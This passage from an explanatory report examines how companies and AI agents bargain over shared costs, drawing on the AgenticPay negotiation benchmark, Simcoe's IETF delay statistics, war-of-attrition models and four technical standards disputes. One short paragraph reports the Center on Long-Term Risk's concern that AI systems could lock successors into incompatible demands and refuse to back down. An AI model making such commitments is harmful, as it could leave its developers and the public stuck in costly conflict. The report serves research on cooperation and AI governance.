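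The results for the coin game were less uniform. Stastny and colleagues scored each pair so that 1 meant an ideal result under at least one of the rules. Pairs with the same rule scored 0.82 or 0.95. When the rules differed, the score depended on which player followed which rule. Pairs scored 0.12 when the first player maximised the total and the second limited inequality, but 0.92 when they swapped rules.

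In this game, some agents also mistook a different idea of fairness for cheating and punished it. People could make the same mistake. If A waits 4.8 weeks because it thinks equal costs are fair, B may conclude that A has broken a promise to wait six.

The study tested flexibility as a remedy. A flexible agent first checked whether its partner was following another acceptable rule, and if so, it picked a rule again at random. It punished its partner only if the partner's behaviour fitted no acceptable rule. In the worst pairing, the score rose from 0.12 to 0.69 if the second agent was flexible and to 0.91 if the first was.

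However, a flexible agent that accepts either rule will end up following the rule of a stubborn partner that accepts only one. Each owner therefore has a reason to build a stubborn agent and hope that the other builds a flexible one, so the owners' original conflict recurs when they choose which kind to build.

All the agents knew each other's payoffs, which real negotiators rarely do. They also predate current language models, so their scores are weak evidence of how today's systems would perform. The argument about flexibility does not depend on the technology and also applies to companies.

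### Language models that agree too easily

In *From Chats to Markets*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested language models on AgenticPay, a set of 160 negotiation tasks. The models acted as buyers and sellers of goods, meals, taxi rides and apartment rentals. In each task, they exchanged messages for up to 20 rounds and tried to agree on a price and other terms, such as the length of a lease or the speed of delivery. Each agent had instructions to keep its preferences secret.

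The price only moves money between the two sides. The surplus depends on the other terms, because the two sides value them differently. If a landlord cares more about a long lease than the tenant cares about avoiding one, both can gain from a long lease at a lower rent. To find such trades, each agent has to infer the other's preferences from its messages and offers.

Liu and colleagues tested five models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and two models with public weights. Each model played both buyer and seller. Depending on the model, negotiations lasted 3.2–6.6 rounds on average, and only 0.6–8.2% ran out of time. But the agreed contracts wasted 33–43% of the possible surplus.

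If A and B wasted 40% of their surplus of 8 and split the rest evenly, each would gain only 2.4, as if each had waited 7.6 weeks when 6 would have been enough.

At most 8.9% of any model's agreements were both efficient and fair. Liu and colleagues counted an agreement as efficient if it came within about 5% of the largest possible surplus, and as fair if the product of the two sides' shares of that surplus was at least 0.2. This fairness standard is generous, since it allows a fully efficient agreement to give one side up to about 72% of the surplus and the other 28%.

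Efficient contracts were often unfair. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced efficient contracts most often, at 21.2%, but many of them strongly favoured one side. GPT-5.4 produced efficient contracts only 14.5% of the time, yet the two models reached contracts that were both efficient and fair about equally often, at 8.5% and 8.1%.

Results were also worse with more parties. Liu and colleagues gave each model a score out of 100 that rewarded efficient, even and quick agreements. The average was 36.4 with one buyer and one seller and 30.7 in larger markets. One of the models with public weights scored lower when it did not first write down a guess about the other side's limits and tactics, and the drop was bigger in larger markets.

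The people in the experiments above often risked getting nothing for a chance at better terms, while these models settled quickly on poor terms. If developers used such agents to negotiate a waiting period, they might be more likely to get a deal but would need to check it for waste. They would probably also give the agents stricter instructions than a shopper would, which could bring back the deadlocks. Each model in AgenticPay negotiated only with a copy of itself, but agents from rival developers might have learned different ideas of a reasonable deal. Stastny and colleagues studied that situation.

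Neither AgenticPay nor the evaluations planned by the Center on Long-Term Risk include tasks in which several parties share the cost of a precaution. The Center, a research organisation concerned with conflict between powerful AI systems, worries that systems able to make binding commitments could make incompatible ones. In its example, two systems each commit a successor to demanding 60% of a resource before either can check what the other has done. Each system could instead promise to back down if the demands clashed, but might refuse because the other could exploit that promise by demanding more.

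The planned evaluations would test whether models recommend commitments that rule out a later safe Pareto improvement, or fail to consider one when it would help. In the center's experience, current models mostly reason poorly about this subject, even when given a lot of background material. The center expects clear failures in only a small share of test cases, and it is unsure how far results from current systems would apply to future ones.

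## Statistics on delay in a standards committee

Laboratory bargaining experiments involve small sums and last a few minutes. Technical standards committees show how long companies take to agree when their own products are at stake. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many internet standards, keeps unusually complete records. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010) uses them to examine whether IETF members took longer to agree once they had a commercial interest in the result.

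Most IETF standards are compatibility standards, which let products from different companies work together. *Delay and de jure standardization* (Simcoe, 2006) reports that the IETF's first meeting, in 1986, drew 21 people and that by 2001 its meetings regularly drew more than 2,000. The early members were mainly academic and government researchers, but employees of private companies made up about half of the participants in 1993 and over 80% by 2001.

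Committees called working groups do much of the work by email, and anyone can submit a draft. A draft needs "rough consensus", which means support from well over half of the active participants. The group's chair judges whether it has that support. Members of the group and then of the whole IETF get a last chance to object, and a board of senior members reviews the result. A draft expires after six months without a revision.

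### When delay is wasteful

In Simcoe's model, each committee member sponsors a rival proposal, and only one can become the standard. Members pay a cost to take part in each round, and each may improve its own proposal. The member with the best proposal then asks the others to accept it and may offer them concessions, such as a technical compromise or cheap patent licences. If anyone refuses, the committee goes to another round. This unanimity rule is stricter than the IETF's rough consensus.

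Some delay is worthwhile in this model, because everyone benefits from a better standard and the proposals improve over time. The committee waits exactly as long as is best for the group if winning brings no private gain, because members' interests then don't conflict. The same is true if concessions work as well as cash payments, because the winner can then fully compensate the others for giving up their own proposals.

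Delay becomes excessive only when winning brings private gains and the side that concedes loses more than the other side gains. Suppose A loses 2 for every 1 that B gains. To make B better off by 2, A would have to give up 4, and it may prefer another round of talks. A and B have a similar problem when they cannot pay each other for weeks of waiting.

Simcoe drew three predictions from the model. Delays should grow as the private gains from winning grow, and they should shrink as concessions become more effective. Larger private gains should cause the most delay where concessions work badly. The prediction about private gains holds only under extra conditions, because a more valuable standard can make everyone more eager to finish.

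Simcoe did not test another implication of the model, that members of a large committee have less reason to hold out because each has only a small chance of winning. A body of three AI developers would lack this advantage. Large committees may lack it too, since they often split into a few coalitions of similar strength, according to Simcoe.

### Measuring a conflict of interest

Nobody can directly observe how much each engineer's employer stood to gain, so Simcoe used as a proxy the share of commercial organisations among those writing to a group's mailing list in the year before someone submitted a draft. He called this the "suit-to-beard ratio", and it averaged 73%. To identify proposals for which concessions were harder to arrange, he recorded whether any author worked for a university or non-profit. Such authors usually work on only one or two standards, so they can't offer a favour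 in another committee in return for support.

Commercial groups might also be slow for other reasons, such as harder technical problems. To allow for this, Simcoe compared standards with the guides and experimental ideas that the IETF publishes without endorsing them as standards. These documents go through the same process, often in the same working group, but no company has to redesign a product to comply with them. A slow chair or an overloaded review board should delay both types, whereas a fight over whose technology to adopt should delay only the standards.

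The data cover 2,601 drafts submitted to 249 working groups between 1993 and 2003 and revised at least once. Of these, 1,053 became proposed standards after an average of 774 days, and 553 became unendorsed documents after an average of 595 days. Nearly all the rest expired.

### How much longer commercial groups took

Each extra percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to unendorsed documents. Commercial participation rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies 234 extra days, or about eight months. Simcoe repeated the calculation in several ways.

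| Comparison | Extra days per percentage point | Extra days for a 30-point rise |
|---|---|---|
| Standards and unendorsed documents | 7.8 | 234 |
| Only documents with similar characteristics | 6.8 | 204 |
| Only documents from the same working group | 5.4 | 162 |
| Adjusted for drafts that changed type | 12.3 | 369 |
| Standards alone, with no comparison group | 4.2 | 126 |

The fourth row allows for the possibility that authors gave up on getting a contentious draft endorsed and published it without endorsement. Simcoe estimated what type of document each draft was originally meant to be from the words in its first version, since standards use capitalized terms such as "MUST" and "SHALL" to mark requirements. The resulting estimate is higher but imprecise, with a 95% range of roughly 1 to 24 days per point.

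The eight-month figure depends heavily on the comparison group. In the main estimate, standards took only about 4.5 days longer for each extra point of commercial participation. The other 3.3 days come from unendorsed documents, which the more commercial groups published faster. Eight months is therefore the right figure only if standards would also have sped up had there been no conflict. The delay for standards alone was closer to four months.

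Standards with academic or non-profit authors took three to six months longer, again relative to unendorsed documents in most of the estimates. This fits the prediction about concessions, but the evidence is weaker. The main estimate of 156 days falls to 92 days for documents from the same working group, and the smaller estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. These authors may also be less willing to compromise, rather than less able to.

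Commercial participation slowed standards most in the IETF groups that dealt with applications and with the transport of data between them. Companies were developing new products there, whereas the basic rules for routing data had been set before the internet became a business. The effect grew from about zero for drafts submitted in 1993 and 1994 to 12 days per point for the latest ones.

These numbers come from the 2010 manuscript. Simcoe's 2008 draft of *Standard Setting Committees* gave a range of 5 to 8 days per point and a total of seven months. Simcoe published the article under the same title in 2012, and its abstract gives the same conclusion without day counts. "Several months" is therefore a safer summary of the slowdown than the exact figure of 7.8 days.

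### What else could explain the slowdown

The IETF became much larger in these years, and its technology became more complex. In his 2006 chapter, Simcoe lists technical complexity and consensus rules among the other factors that may affect a committee's speed. The comparison group removes the effect of anything that slowed both types of document equally. Simcoe also controlled for the year, the field of technology, draft length and how busy the working group was.

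He could not fully rule out causes that slow only standards, and only in commercial groups. The most plausible one is extra care. If many companies are about to build a standard into their products, a mistake in it will be expensive, so engineers have good reason to check it for longer even if nobody is holding out. In earlier versions of the study, standards that took longer later received more citations. This could mean the delay improved them, or that important standards take longer.

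The proxy is also imperfect, because a working group full of company employees has no conflict if they all prefer the same design. Simcoe tried a second measure, based on the patents of the companies with proposals before each group. Patents are a more specific reason to fight over a standard, but this measure had no clear link to the gap between standards and unendorsed documents. He suggests it may be too noisy, since few of a large company's patents matter for any one standard.

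Together, the results are good evidence that commercial interests slowed the IETF and moderately good evidence that conflict over who would benefit was the reason. They don't show that such conflict was the main cause of delay, since all the variables in the main estimate combined explain only 18% of the variation in how long documents took.

The study's main estimates leave out the drafts that expired, about 36% of the total. IETF participants told Simcoe that many of these were failed standards. In a further test that included them, commercial participation still slowed standards relative to unendorsed documents, but that test assumed that every expired draft would eventually have been published. How often a conflict of interest prevents a standard altogether therefore remains unknown.

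All 249 working groups belonged to one organisation, which anyone could join. It had very few competitors, so a company that disliked a group's direction could not easily take its proposal elsewhere. A standards body for AI developers would have only a handful of members, and any of them could leave and continue alone. The direction of Simcoe's result probably applies to such a body, but the number of days does not.

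### Why companies use committees at all

If committees are this slow, companies could instead each launch a product and let the market choose. In Farrell and Saloner's model, the committee is slower but still does better than the market. This is because companies that both insist on their own design in a committee lose time and can try again, whereas in the market both may already have built factories or sold products, leaving them stuck with incompatible designs. For A and B, this favours talks over fixing rival release dates, as long as dealing with the danger can wait until the talks finish.

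Farrell and Saloner model the committee as a war of attrition between evenly matched companies that know all the payoffs. Such companies would do better to toss a coin at the start. A and B could each expect to gain 4 by tossing a coin to choose between their drafts, compared with 2 by holding out.

### A coin toss or a neutral vote

Unlike a coin toss, holding out can reveal which proposal is better. In the model in *Choosing the rules for consensus standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2012), each of two sponsors knows the quality of its own proposal but not of the other's. Having a better proposal increases what a sponsor gains by winning but doesn't change what it gets by giving in. Sponsors of better proposals therefore hold out longer, so the better proposal wins.

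Farrell and Simcoe's 2009 draft of the article includes a formula for how long this takes. It depends on vested interest, *v*, which is the winner's extra gain divided by the loser's gain. Suppose that A and B each write a draft whose quality *q* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The side whose draft they adopt gains 6*q* and the other gains 2*q*, so *v* is (6 − 2) / 2 = 2. If *r* is the rate at which both sides discount the future, a side with a draft of quality *q* gives in after

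(*v* / *r*) × ln[1 / (1 − *q*²)]

At a discount rate of 10% a month, a side gives in after about 0.8 months if its draft has a quality of 0.2, after 5.8 months if the quality is 0.5, and after more than 20 months if it is 0.8. The longest delays therefore occur when both drafts are good, which is also when the choice between them matters least.

The table compares four ways for A and B to decide. The gains are averages over all possible pairs of drafts, after allowing for losses from delay.

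| Procedure | Combined gain of A and B |
|---|---|
| Hold out until one side gives in | 3.66 |
| Toss a coin at once | 4.00 |
| Hold out for 0.8 months, then toss a coin | 4.37 |
| Adopt the better draft at once (impossible without knowing the qualities) | 5.33 |

Holding out always selects the better draft, but the delay uses up nearly a third of its value. An immediate coin toss wastes no time but often picks the worse draft. The best of the three feasible procedures is to hold out just long enough for sides with drafts below 0.2 to give in, and then toss a coin.

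This works even if both sides know the coin toss is coming. Just before it, a side with a draft of quality 0.2 expects the other draft's quality to be 0.6, so it gains 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 by giving in. If it waits for the toss, it has an even chance of getting that 1.2 or 6 × 0.2, which is also 1.2. A side does better to give in if its draft is worse than 0.2 and to wait if it is better.

The ranking depends on how much more the winner gains than the other side. If the winner gained only twice as much and the total gain were the same, holding out to the end would produce 4.27 and beat an immediate coin toss. As the two sides' gains become equal, the delay disappears and the committee picks the better draft at once. As in the simpler war of attrition, greater impatience speeds up the settlement but doesn't change these totals.

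Farrell and Simcoe therefore suggest reducing what the winner gains, for instance by requiring companies to license their patents on fair terms. They show that this need not weaken the incentive to write a good proposal. Improving a proposal that will lose anyway is harmful in their model, because it only prolongs the dispute. An AI standards body might apply the same idea by not adopting any one company's existing tests unchanged, or by helping the other companies pay to switch to them.

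### Who could break a deadlock

Few boards of directors would agree to a coin toss to settle when they can release a product. Farrell and Simcoe propose giving a tie-breaking vote to a neutral member, who does not need to know which proposal is better. A government could play a similar role by accepting whatever the companies agree on before a deadline and choosing for them if they miss it. So could a large customer with enough influence to settle the matter by picking one proposal.

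Companies will find a tie-breaking rule easier to accept before they know how good their own proposals are. Once a company knows its proposal is strong, it prefers to keep holding out because it expects to win. Developers who want a tie-breaker would therefore do best to write it into a standards body's rules at the start.

The person with the casting vote also has to be neutral. In the preliminary paper *Multilateral War of Attrition with Majority Rule*, Eraslan, Evdokimov and Niu (2023) model two competing players and a chair that has its own demands. The chair can concede to either player, each player can concede only to the chair, and one concession is enough for a deal. Delay is still possible under some conditions. A cloud company that supplies chips to one developer and invests in another might have a similar stake in the result.

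Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, describe other ways in which committees try to avoid deadlock:

- They start early, before companies commit to rival designs, although companies contribute less when they see no commercial opportunity yet.
- They standardise only the parts on which members agree and leave the rest open.
- They place competing interests in separate committees, which works if the market has room for several standards.

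AI developers could use partial agreement, for example by settling how to test a model for dangerous abilities before they argue about how long a failed test should delay it. This would leave the most expensive question for last, but they would be arguing about the same measurements. Separate committees suit safety less well, because a waiting period that half of the developers reject may protect nobody, whereas two incompatible video formats can coexist.

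### Standards that enforce themselves

The main limit on applying this evidence to AI is that a compatibility standard largely enforces itself. Once most companies have adopted one, a company that ignores it makes products that do not work with anyone else's. Simcoe chose standards committees partly because this let him measure delays in reaching agreement separately from problems of monitoring and enforcement.

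A costly safety rule instead gives each company an incentive to break it. If B waits six weeks before releasing its model, A can win customers by releasing at once. Companies in the IETF have no such temptation to cheat once they agree on a standard, so the IETF resembles only the bargaining phase in Fearon's account of treaties. AI developers would also have to negotiate inspections and penalties, which could make their talks slower than the IETF's.

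Some joint safety measures resemble compatibility standards more than others do. Simcoe (2013), in *Governing the Anti-commons*, notes that an endorsement may be enough to secure compliance when users gain a lot from being on the same system, and that certification can add a reason to comply when they gain less. A common format for reporting accidents might need little enforcement, because each developer that used it could read the others' reports more easily. A waiting period offers no such benefit to the developer that waits, so a standards body's endorsement would do little to make developers observe it.

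## Case histories of technical standards

Simcoe's figures on the IETF measure how long companies took to agree, but not what made them agree or give up. Individual disputes are better evidence of that. In four well-known disputes, rival camps said they wanted a common standard, but each wanted it to be its own design. The camps reached a deal on 56k modems and American high-definition television, but went to market separately with ultra-wideband radio and high-definition video discs.

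Farrell and Simcoe list several reasons why a company may gain more than others when the industry picks its design. The company may own patents on the design, have a head start in building products that use it, or have customers who already own such products.

### Ultra-wideband radio, 2003–2006

Ultra-wideband radio sends data in billions of very short pulses spread over a wide range of frequencies. It was expected to link nearby devices as Bluetooth does, but up to 500 times faster, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ultrawide Gap on Ultrawideband*. In December 2002 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which also sets the Wi-Fi standards, approved a project to write a common standard and gave the work to a task group called 802.15.3a. IEEE standards are voluntary, but manufacturers know that a common one gives them a much larger market.

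Intel and Texas Instruments belonged to an alliance that backed one design, while Motorola and XtremeSpectrum, a company Motorola later bought, backed another. If the group had chosen either design, the other camp would presumably have had to redesign its chips and give up any head start, and it might also have owed royalties. *Classical UWB Backers Offer Free Patent License* (Fleishman, 2003) reports that Motorola and XtremeSpectrum tried to remove the concern about royalties in October 2003 by promising free use of their patents if their design won. Texas Instruments wanted to make the same offer but had not persuaded all of its partners.

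A design needed 75% of the votes to become the ultra-wideband standard. According to CommLawBlog's *FCC Wraps Up Ultra-Long Ultra-Wideband Proceeding* (2010), both camps brought in extra voters, which the rules allowed, and neither reached 75%. Such a rule favours whoever wants to block a design. If 100 voters split 60 to 40, the larger camp has to grow from 60 voters to 120 to win, and it needs three more for every voter the smaller camp adds.

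The Intel camp's design had majority support but failed a confirmation vote. Afterwards, an unnamed source told Light Reading that the design would eventually win, and that only the timing and technical compromises were in doubt (*UWB in Limbo*). The source thought the main obstacle was that the Intel camp had not guaranteed free patents. As in the war of attrition, a camp that expects to win has little reason to give way. By March 2004, Intel's alliance was going ahead with its own standard outside the deadlocked group, according to *More Ultrawideband Confusion* (Kubicki, 2004).

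The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio in the United States, could have given one side the advantage. The Intel camp asked it to waive a technical rule, and the Motorola camp objected that this would let its rival transmit at four times the intended power. In 2005 the FCC granted the waiver but worded it so that both designs got the same increase in power.

People who followed the talks disagree about who refused to compromise. Microwave Journal's *UWB standardization collapses* blames both camps, which turned down a proposal from the company Pulse~LINK for a standard that supported both designs. In *withdrawal of the 802.15.3a PAR*, an email to IEEE staff, Heile (2006) wrote that one alliance was willing to go ahead with a joint proposal, but the other refused and had enough votes to block it. Heile chaired the working group that oversaw the task group, so he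 was well placed to know. But he did not name the alliance or describe the joint proposal, so it is unclear how much each side would have had to give up.

On 19 January 2006, 94.7% of the IEEE's ultra-wideband task group voted to disband. Intel's alliance had already turned to a European standards body in August 2005, as eWeek reported, so it probably had less to lose when the IEEE talks ended. By 2010, ultra-wideband was selling well in radar and imaging, but consumers could buy little more than a few wireless USB adapters, a microphone and some home video products. CommLawBlog blames the dispute for the limited consumer market.

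### Blu-ray and HD DVD, 2005

Toshiba, NEC and Sanyo promoted HD DVD as the successor to the DVD, while Sony and Matsushita, the maker of Panasonic products, developed Blu-ray. The Los Angeles Times (2005) compared the two formats shortly after talks between the two groups failed.

| | HD DVD | Blu-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity per layer | 15 gigabytes | 25 gigabytes |
| Thickness of the recorded layer | 0.6 mm, as on a DVD | 0.1 mm |
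| Main patent holders | Toshiba, NEC, Time Warner | Sony, Philips, Matsushita, Pioneer |
| Film studios in support | Warner, Universal, Paramount | Sony, Disney |
| Planned launch | Winter 2005 | Spring 2006 |

Both camps said a single format would be best, because it would help persuade customers to replace their DVDs. Talks on merging the formats began early in 2005 and leaned towards the Blu-ray disc. Toshiba objected that its disc would be cheaper to make because it was closer to the existing DVD, according to TV Technology's *DVD talks stall*. Toshiba's camp would have lost this advantage if the talks had settled on Blu-ray, and Sony's camp would have lost its disc's extra capacity if they had settled on HD DVD.

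Sony proposed a hybrid with the physical structure of Blu-ray and the data structure of HD DVD, which Toshiba apparently rejected (The Register, 2005). The hybrid gave each side something, but the disc was probably the more expensive part to change, and Toshiba would have conceded it completely. The recorded layer had to be either 0.1 mm or 0.6 mm thick, so the camps could not settle on a value in between, as A and B can with weeks of waiting. A larger share of the royalties could in principle have compensated Toshiba.

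In May the presidents of Sony, Toshiba and Matsushita met to break the deadlock. According to The Register's *Toshiba, Sony fail to agree* (2005), each in effect told the others to give up their format. Parts makers and film studios in Toshiba's camp were also pressing it not to concede. During the talks, Toshiba announced a three-layer disc that held 45 gigabytes, which weakened Sony's argument about capacity.

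One obstacle was a factual question about manufacturing. CDRinfo's *Next-gen DVD talks collapse* reported that Toshiba's Yoshihide Fujii said a merger based on the 0.1 mm layer was still possible if that disc reached satisfactory production and cost levels. Industry sources said it had not yet reached them. If Sony expected those costs to fall quickly and Toshiba did not, each could sincerely believe that its own disc was better for everyone.

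Fujii called late August the practical time limit for a merger. According to CDRinfo, a Toshiba spokeswoman said the company had to start writing software by then for players due at the end of 2005. TV Technology's *DVD format war now likely* reported that neither side yielded before time ran out. The camps let the talks lapse to protect the 2005 launch, but the deadline was less firm than it seemed, because the launch slipped by three months. ABC News' *HD DVD vs. Blu-ray Disc* gives the release date of Toshiba's first player as 31 March 2006.

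HD DVD and Blu-ray competed in the shops for about two years, until Toshiba gave up HD DVD in February 2008. Farrell and Simcoe say the film studios played a significant part in settling the contest. Sony also put a Blu-ray drive in every PlayStation 3, so people who bought the console to play games got a Blu-ray player with it.

### The 56k modem, 1997–1998

A modem connects a computer to the internet over a telephone line. In late 1996, US Robotics and the rival camp of Rockwell and Lucent prepared modems that could receive data at 56 kilobits per second, about 66% faster than the fastest models then on sale. Customers could reach this speed only if their internet provider used the same design. The Los Angeles Times article *Rival Wants to Chip Into Rockwell Lead in the Modem Race* reported that a standard might take a year or more and that neither camp would wait for it.

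According to *Adoption Delay in a Standards War* (Rysman, 2003), the two designs performed equally well. In the paper's model, customers may put off buying when sellers split between two such standards, but buy at once when there is only one. Both camps therefore stood to gain sales from a common standard. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates communications standards, began work on one in March 1997.

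The camps could adopt either design or a mixture, and the choice affected who would pay royalties. 3Com had bought US Robotics and so controlled patent rights that the inventor Brent Townshend had sold to that company. A week before a decisive ITU meeting in December, 3Com announced that it would license its patents on the future standard for a single payment of $100,000, or for royalties of at most $150,000 per manufacturer. Townshend would separately collect $1.25 per modem, so a company that sold a million modems would owe him $1.25 million, more than eight times 3Com's maximum.

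3Com said it was disclosing its prices to speed up the talks. Rockwell replied that Townshend's patents, which were still pending, were not fundamental to its own design. It also asked why 3Com had kept quiet about the patents during a year of discussions, as Tech Monitor reported.

At the meeting, Lucent offered a compromise, 3Com made concessions and Intel brokered a deal that mixed the two designs roughly equally. According to Tech Monitor, 3Com said that free software would upgrade its existing modems to the agreed design, while many of its rivals' modems would need new chips at the sellers' expense. 3Com had a reason to exaggerate this difference, but if it was right, the Rockwell and Lucent camp accepted a larger share of the switching cost to end the dispute.

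Lost sales probably did the most to bring the camps together. Earlier that week, 3Com had admitted that uncertainty over the standard was slowing sales and had contributed to its lower profits. Delay was costing both sides money, and the mixed design meant that neither had to concede everything. In Computerworld New Zealand's *Lucent and 3Com end 56K modem feud*, a Lucent spokesman said that neither company had wanted to give up its own technology, but it made sense to do so once they knew what the common standard would look like.

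The ITU agreed on the specifications on 6 February 1998, 11 months after starting work. One of its chairmen called this the fastest progress ever on an ITU modem standard, according to ITU's *Agreement reached on 56K Modem standard* (1998). Final approval followed in September.

In the deal, the companies agreed on how modems would work but not on what some of them owed for the technology. Rockwell fought Townshend in court for three years before settling, IT World Canada reported. Agreeing on the design first kept the patent dispute from holding up sales, but companies that adopted the standard could not be sure what it would cost them.

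### American high-definition television, 1993

The FCC was to approve a single system for high-definition television in the United States. Its advisory committee, led by former FCC chairman Richard Wiley, started with 23 proposed systems in the mid-1980s. By 1993 three groups remained: General Instrument with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Zenith with AT&T, and a consortium that included Philips, Thomson and NBC. The winner could expect royalties worth billions of dollars. Television stations would have to spend more than $1 million each on new equipment, apparently whichever group won.

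The groups began to share the risk before they had a common design. In May 1992, AT&T and Zenith agreed in principle to share royalties with General Instrument and MIT if any of their systems won (Los Angeles Times, 1992). They did not disclose the terms.

An invented example shows why such a deal is attractive. Suppose three groups each have a one-in-three chance of winning $3 billion in royalties. Each can expect $1 billion on average, but two of them will end up with nothing. If they agree to share the royalties equally, each gets $1 billion for certain, and they save the cost of fighting on. Such a deal, like a tie-breaking rule, is easiest to reach before anyone knows who will win.

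After three months of talks, the three groups agreed on 24 May 1993 to merge their systems. TV Technology's *HDTV Standards Group Celebrates 30th Anniversary* lists seven members of the resulting Grand Alliance and describes the plan as combining the best parts of each design. A week before the announcement, computer companies had threatened to withdraw their support if the standard did not work well with computers. The alliance chose to transmit complete frames one after another and to use square pixels, which MIT News describes as important for compatibility with computers.

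The partners pooled their patents less thoroughly than their designs. According to MIT News, by 1997 MIT was handling inquiries about its own television patents, and the committee that documented the standard had not worked out which firms owned the patents a manufacturer would need. Manufacturers therefore had no single place to buy a licence, even though the partners shared royalties.

Payments also influenced the choice of sound system. Dolby, whose technology was a candidate, offered Zenith a 25% discount on patent royalties in return for its vote, according to a newspaper report summarised in TV Technology's *Grand payments for the Grand Alliance*. Zenith switched its vote to Dolby, though it is unclear whether it accepted the discount. Unlike the side payments in the bargaining models, a payment for a vote can lead to a worse design, because the voters gain from the payment but customers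 have to use the design.

### Krasner on power in international communications

Governments have had similar disputes over communications. In 1991 the political scientist Stephen Krasner used these disputes to criticise research on international regimes, the shared principles, rules and procedures by which states manage an issue. He argued that scholars had concentrated on cheating and poor information, and therefore on how institutions could help everyone reach the Pareto frontier. He thought that in communications, states mostly disagreed about which point on the frontier to choose, and that the more powerful states got their way.

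| Issue | Balance of power | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Radio broadcasting across borders | Very uneven, with no agreement on basic principles | No regime |
| Remote sensing (observing other countries from satellites) | Very uneven, with no agreement on basic principles | No regime |
| Radio spectrum | More even, and states needed to coordinate | Regime |
| Telecommunications | More even, and states needed to coordinate | Regime |

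A country with a strong transmitter can broadcast to its neighbours without their consent, and a country with a satellite can photograph them, so states with these abilities had little reason to accept limits. But no state alone could prevent interference between its stations and foreign ones on the same frequency, or connect an international telephone call, which needs equipment at both ends.

Krasner thought institutions were useful, since every state would have been worse off without a regime for radio spectrum or telecommunications. But he found that states fought over the terms when new technology shifted the balance of power, from the 1970s for spectrum and from the 1980s for telecommunications. In both cases, he found, their relative bargaining power mostly decided the result. Fearon objected that coordination and enforcement are not alternatives, since almost every attempt at cooperation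 involves both.

The four standards disputes partly support Krasner's claim that power decides who gets the better terms, if power means being able to manage without an agreement. But researchers have to measure power before they know the result. If they infer it from who got the better terms, the claim is true by definition.

### What ended each deadlock

| Dispute | Length of the talks | Compromise on offer | What ended the deadlock |
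|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-wideband | 3 years | Joint proposal, which one camp blocked | A vote to disband |
| Video discs | At most 8 months | Blu-ray disc with HD DVD data structure, which Toshiba rejected | Toshiba's launch schedule |
| 56k modems | 11 months | Roughly equal mixture, which both accepted | Lost sales and a broker |
| High-definition television | 3 months, after years of competition | Merged system, which all three groups accepted | Pressure from computer makers and the committee's chairman |

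All four sets of talks produced a hybrid proposal, but agreeing on one was harder. The modem companies accepted theirs when it mixed the designs roughly equally, while Sony's hybrid left Toshiba with the less valuable half. A hybrid probably has to divide both the technology and the costs in a way the parties accept. Developers who merged their safety tests could face the same difficulty if most of the final version came from one company.

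Royalties only partly explain the outcome. The television groups had begun sharing them a year before the merger, so each had less to lose by giving up its own design. But the modem companies reached a deal while royalties were still in dispute, and an offer of free patents did not persuade the Intel camp to accept Motorola's design. Even with free patents, accepting it would have meant paying to redesign chips and losing a head start.

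A deadline helps only if both sides lose by missing it, as they would have in the Kennedy Round. Toshiba and Sony faced a deadline because of Toshiba's product launch, and when they missed it, each could still launch its own product. A release date for an AI model might likewise end talks on a waiting period without an agreement.

At the start of each of the four disputes, no company was strong enough to impose its design. Intel helped settle the modem dispute, in which neither design was its own, but it led one of the camps in the ultra-wideband dispute. Wiley could encourage the television groups to merge, and they knew that the FCC might otherwise choose only one of them. This gave him influence that Heile lacked, because members of the IEEE group could leave and sell their products without its approval.

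Whether the companies could go to market alone matches the outcomes best. The television groups needed the FCC's approval, and they made a deal. Talks failed among the disc and ultra-wideband companies, which didn't need approval. The modem companies could also sell without a standard, but they made a deal because they had already tried that and were losing sales. If the same holds for AI, developers who can release their models without anyone's permission will find it easy to walk away from talks, and a law requiring approval before release would make a deal more likely.

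### Rival explanations and the choice of cases

Each outcome has other plausible explanations. Heile thought it was probably too early to write an ultra-wideband standard, given the uncertainty about regulation and the market. He said regulation was not a factor in the decision to disband, but if the technology was not ready, there may have been little to gain from an agreement. Weak demand or better alternatives may also explain the scarcity of products in 2010.

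Some companies may not have wanted a common standard. *Forking, Fragmentation and Splintering* (2017) observes that someone often opposes attempts to agree on a particular standard. It also argues that incompatible standards are most wasteful when users gain a lot from using the same system, have similar tastes and cannot easily make the systems work together later. Video discs met the last condition only in part, because LG unveiled a player that handled both formats in January 2007.

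Overconfidence is as good an explanation for the failed disc talks as a dispute over costs. Each camp may have expected to win in the shops and so seen no surplus to divide, even though one of them had to be wrong. The modem deal may have been easy because the designs performed equally well, so nobody had to accept a slower modem. Greenstein and Rysman (2004), in *Coordination costs and standard setting*, argue that the usual model of a standards war is misleading for 56k modems, and examine how market events and the ITU talks influenced each other.

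Contemporary reports indicate that the television talks were about more than royalties. Los Angeles Times' *Rivals Agree to Combine Standard for HDTV Systems* (1993) reported that differences over technical design, not money, kept the groups negotiating until shortly before the announcement. Los Angeles Times' *Vying HDTV Groups Find Accord on Joint Standard* reported that the deal also nearly failed over which system would create the most American jobs. A dispute over design can also be a dispute over money, since a group whose technology makes it into the standard can charge for it. But engineers may also simply have disagreed about which picture was better.

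Famous disputes are a poor guide to how often companies fail to agree. People remember the fight over video discs because both camps advertised to the public, while few have heard of the standards that engineers settled quickly. Farrell and Simcoe note that many of the best-known standards wars involve media formats. They also think economists have paid more attention to market battles than to committees, perhaps because battles are easier to analyse.

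In January 2006, rival camps working on a faster version of Wi-Fi agreed unanimously on a compromise draft at the same IEEE meeting where the ultra-wideband project ended. Network Computing's *UWB Derails But Wi-Fi Stays On Track* (2006) reports that an alliance led by Intel had held up the Wi-Fi draft for two months. The two disputes shared a parent organisation and a leading company, so neither factor can explain why only one ended in agreement. One likely reason is that Wi-Fi already had millions of users whose old equipment had to work with the new, which made it less attractive for companies to proceed without their rivals, while ultra-wideband had no such customers to lose.

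## How other industries have divided the cost of joint safety

Nuclear utilities, oil companies and brokers share the bill for inspections, emergency equipment or accident damage. Their agreements are closer to a joint safety measure than the earlier disputes, in which companies were choosing a design for products they wanted to sell. Five of the bodies that these industries pay into use quite different formulas to divide the cost.

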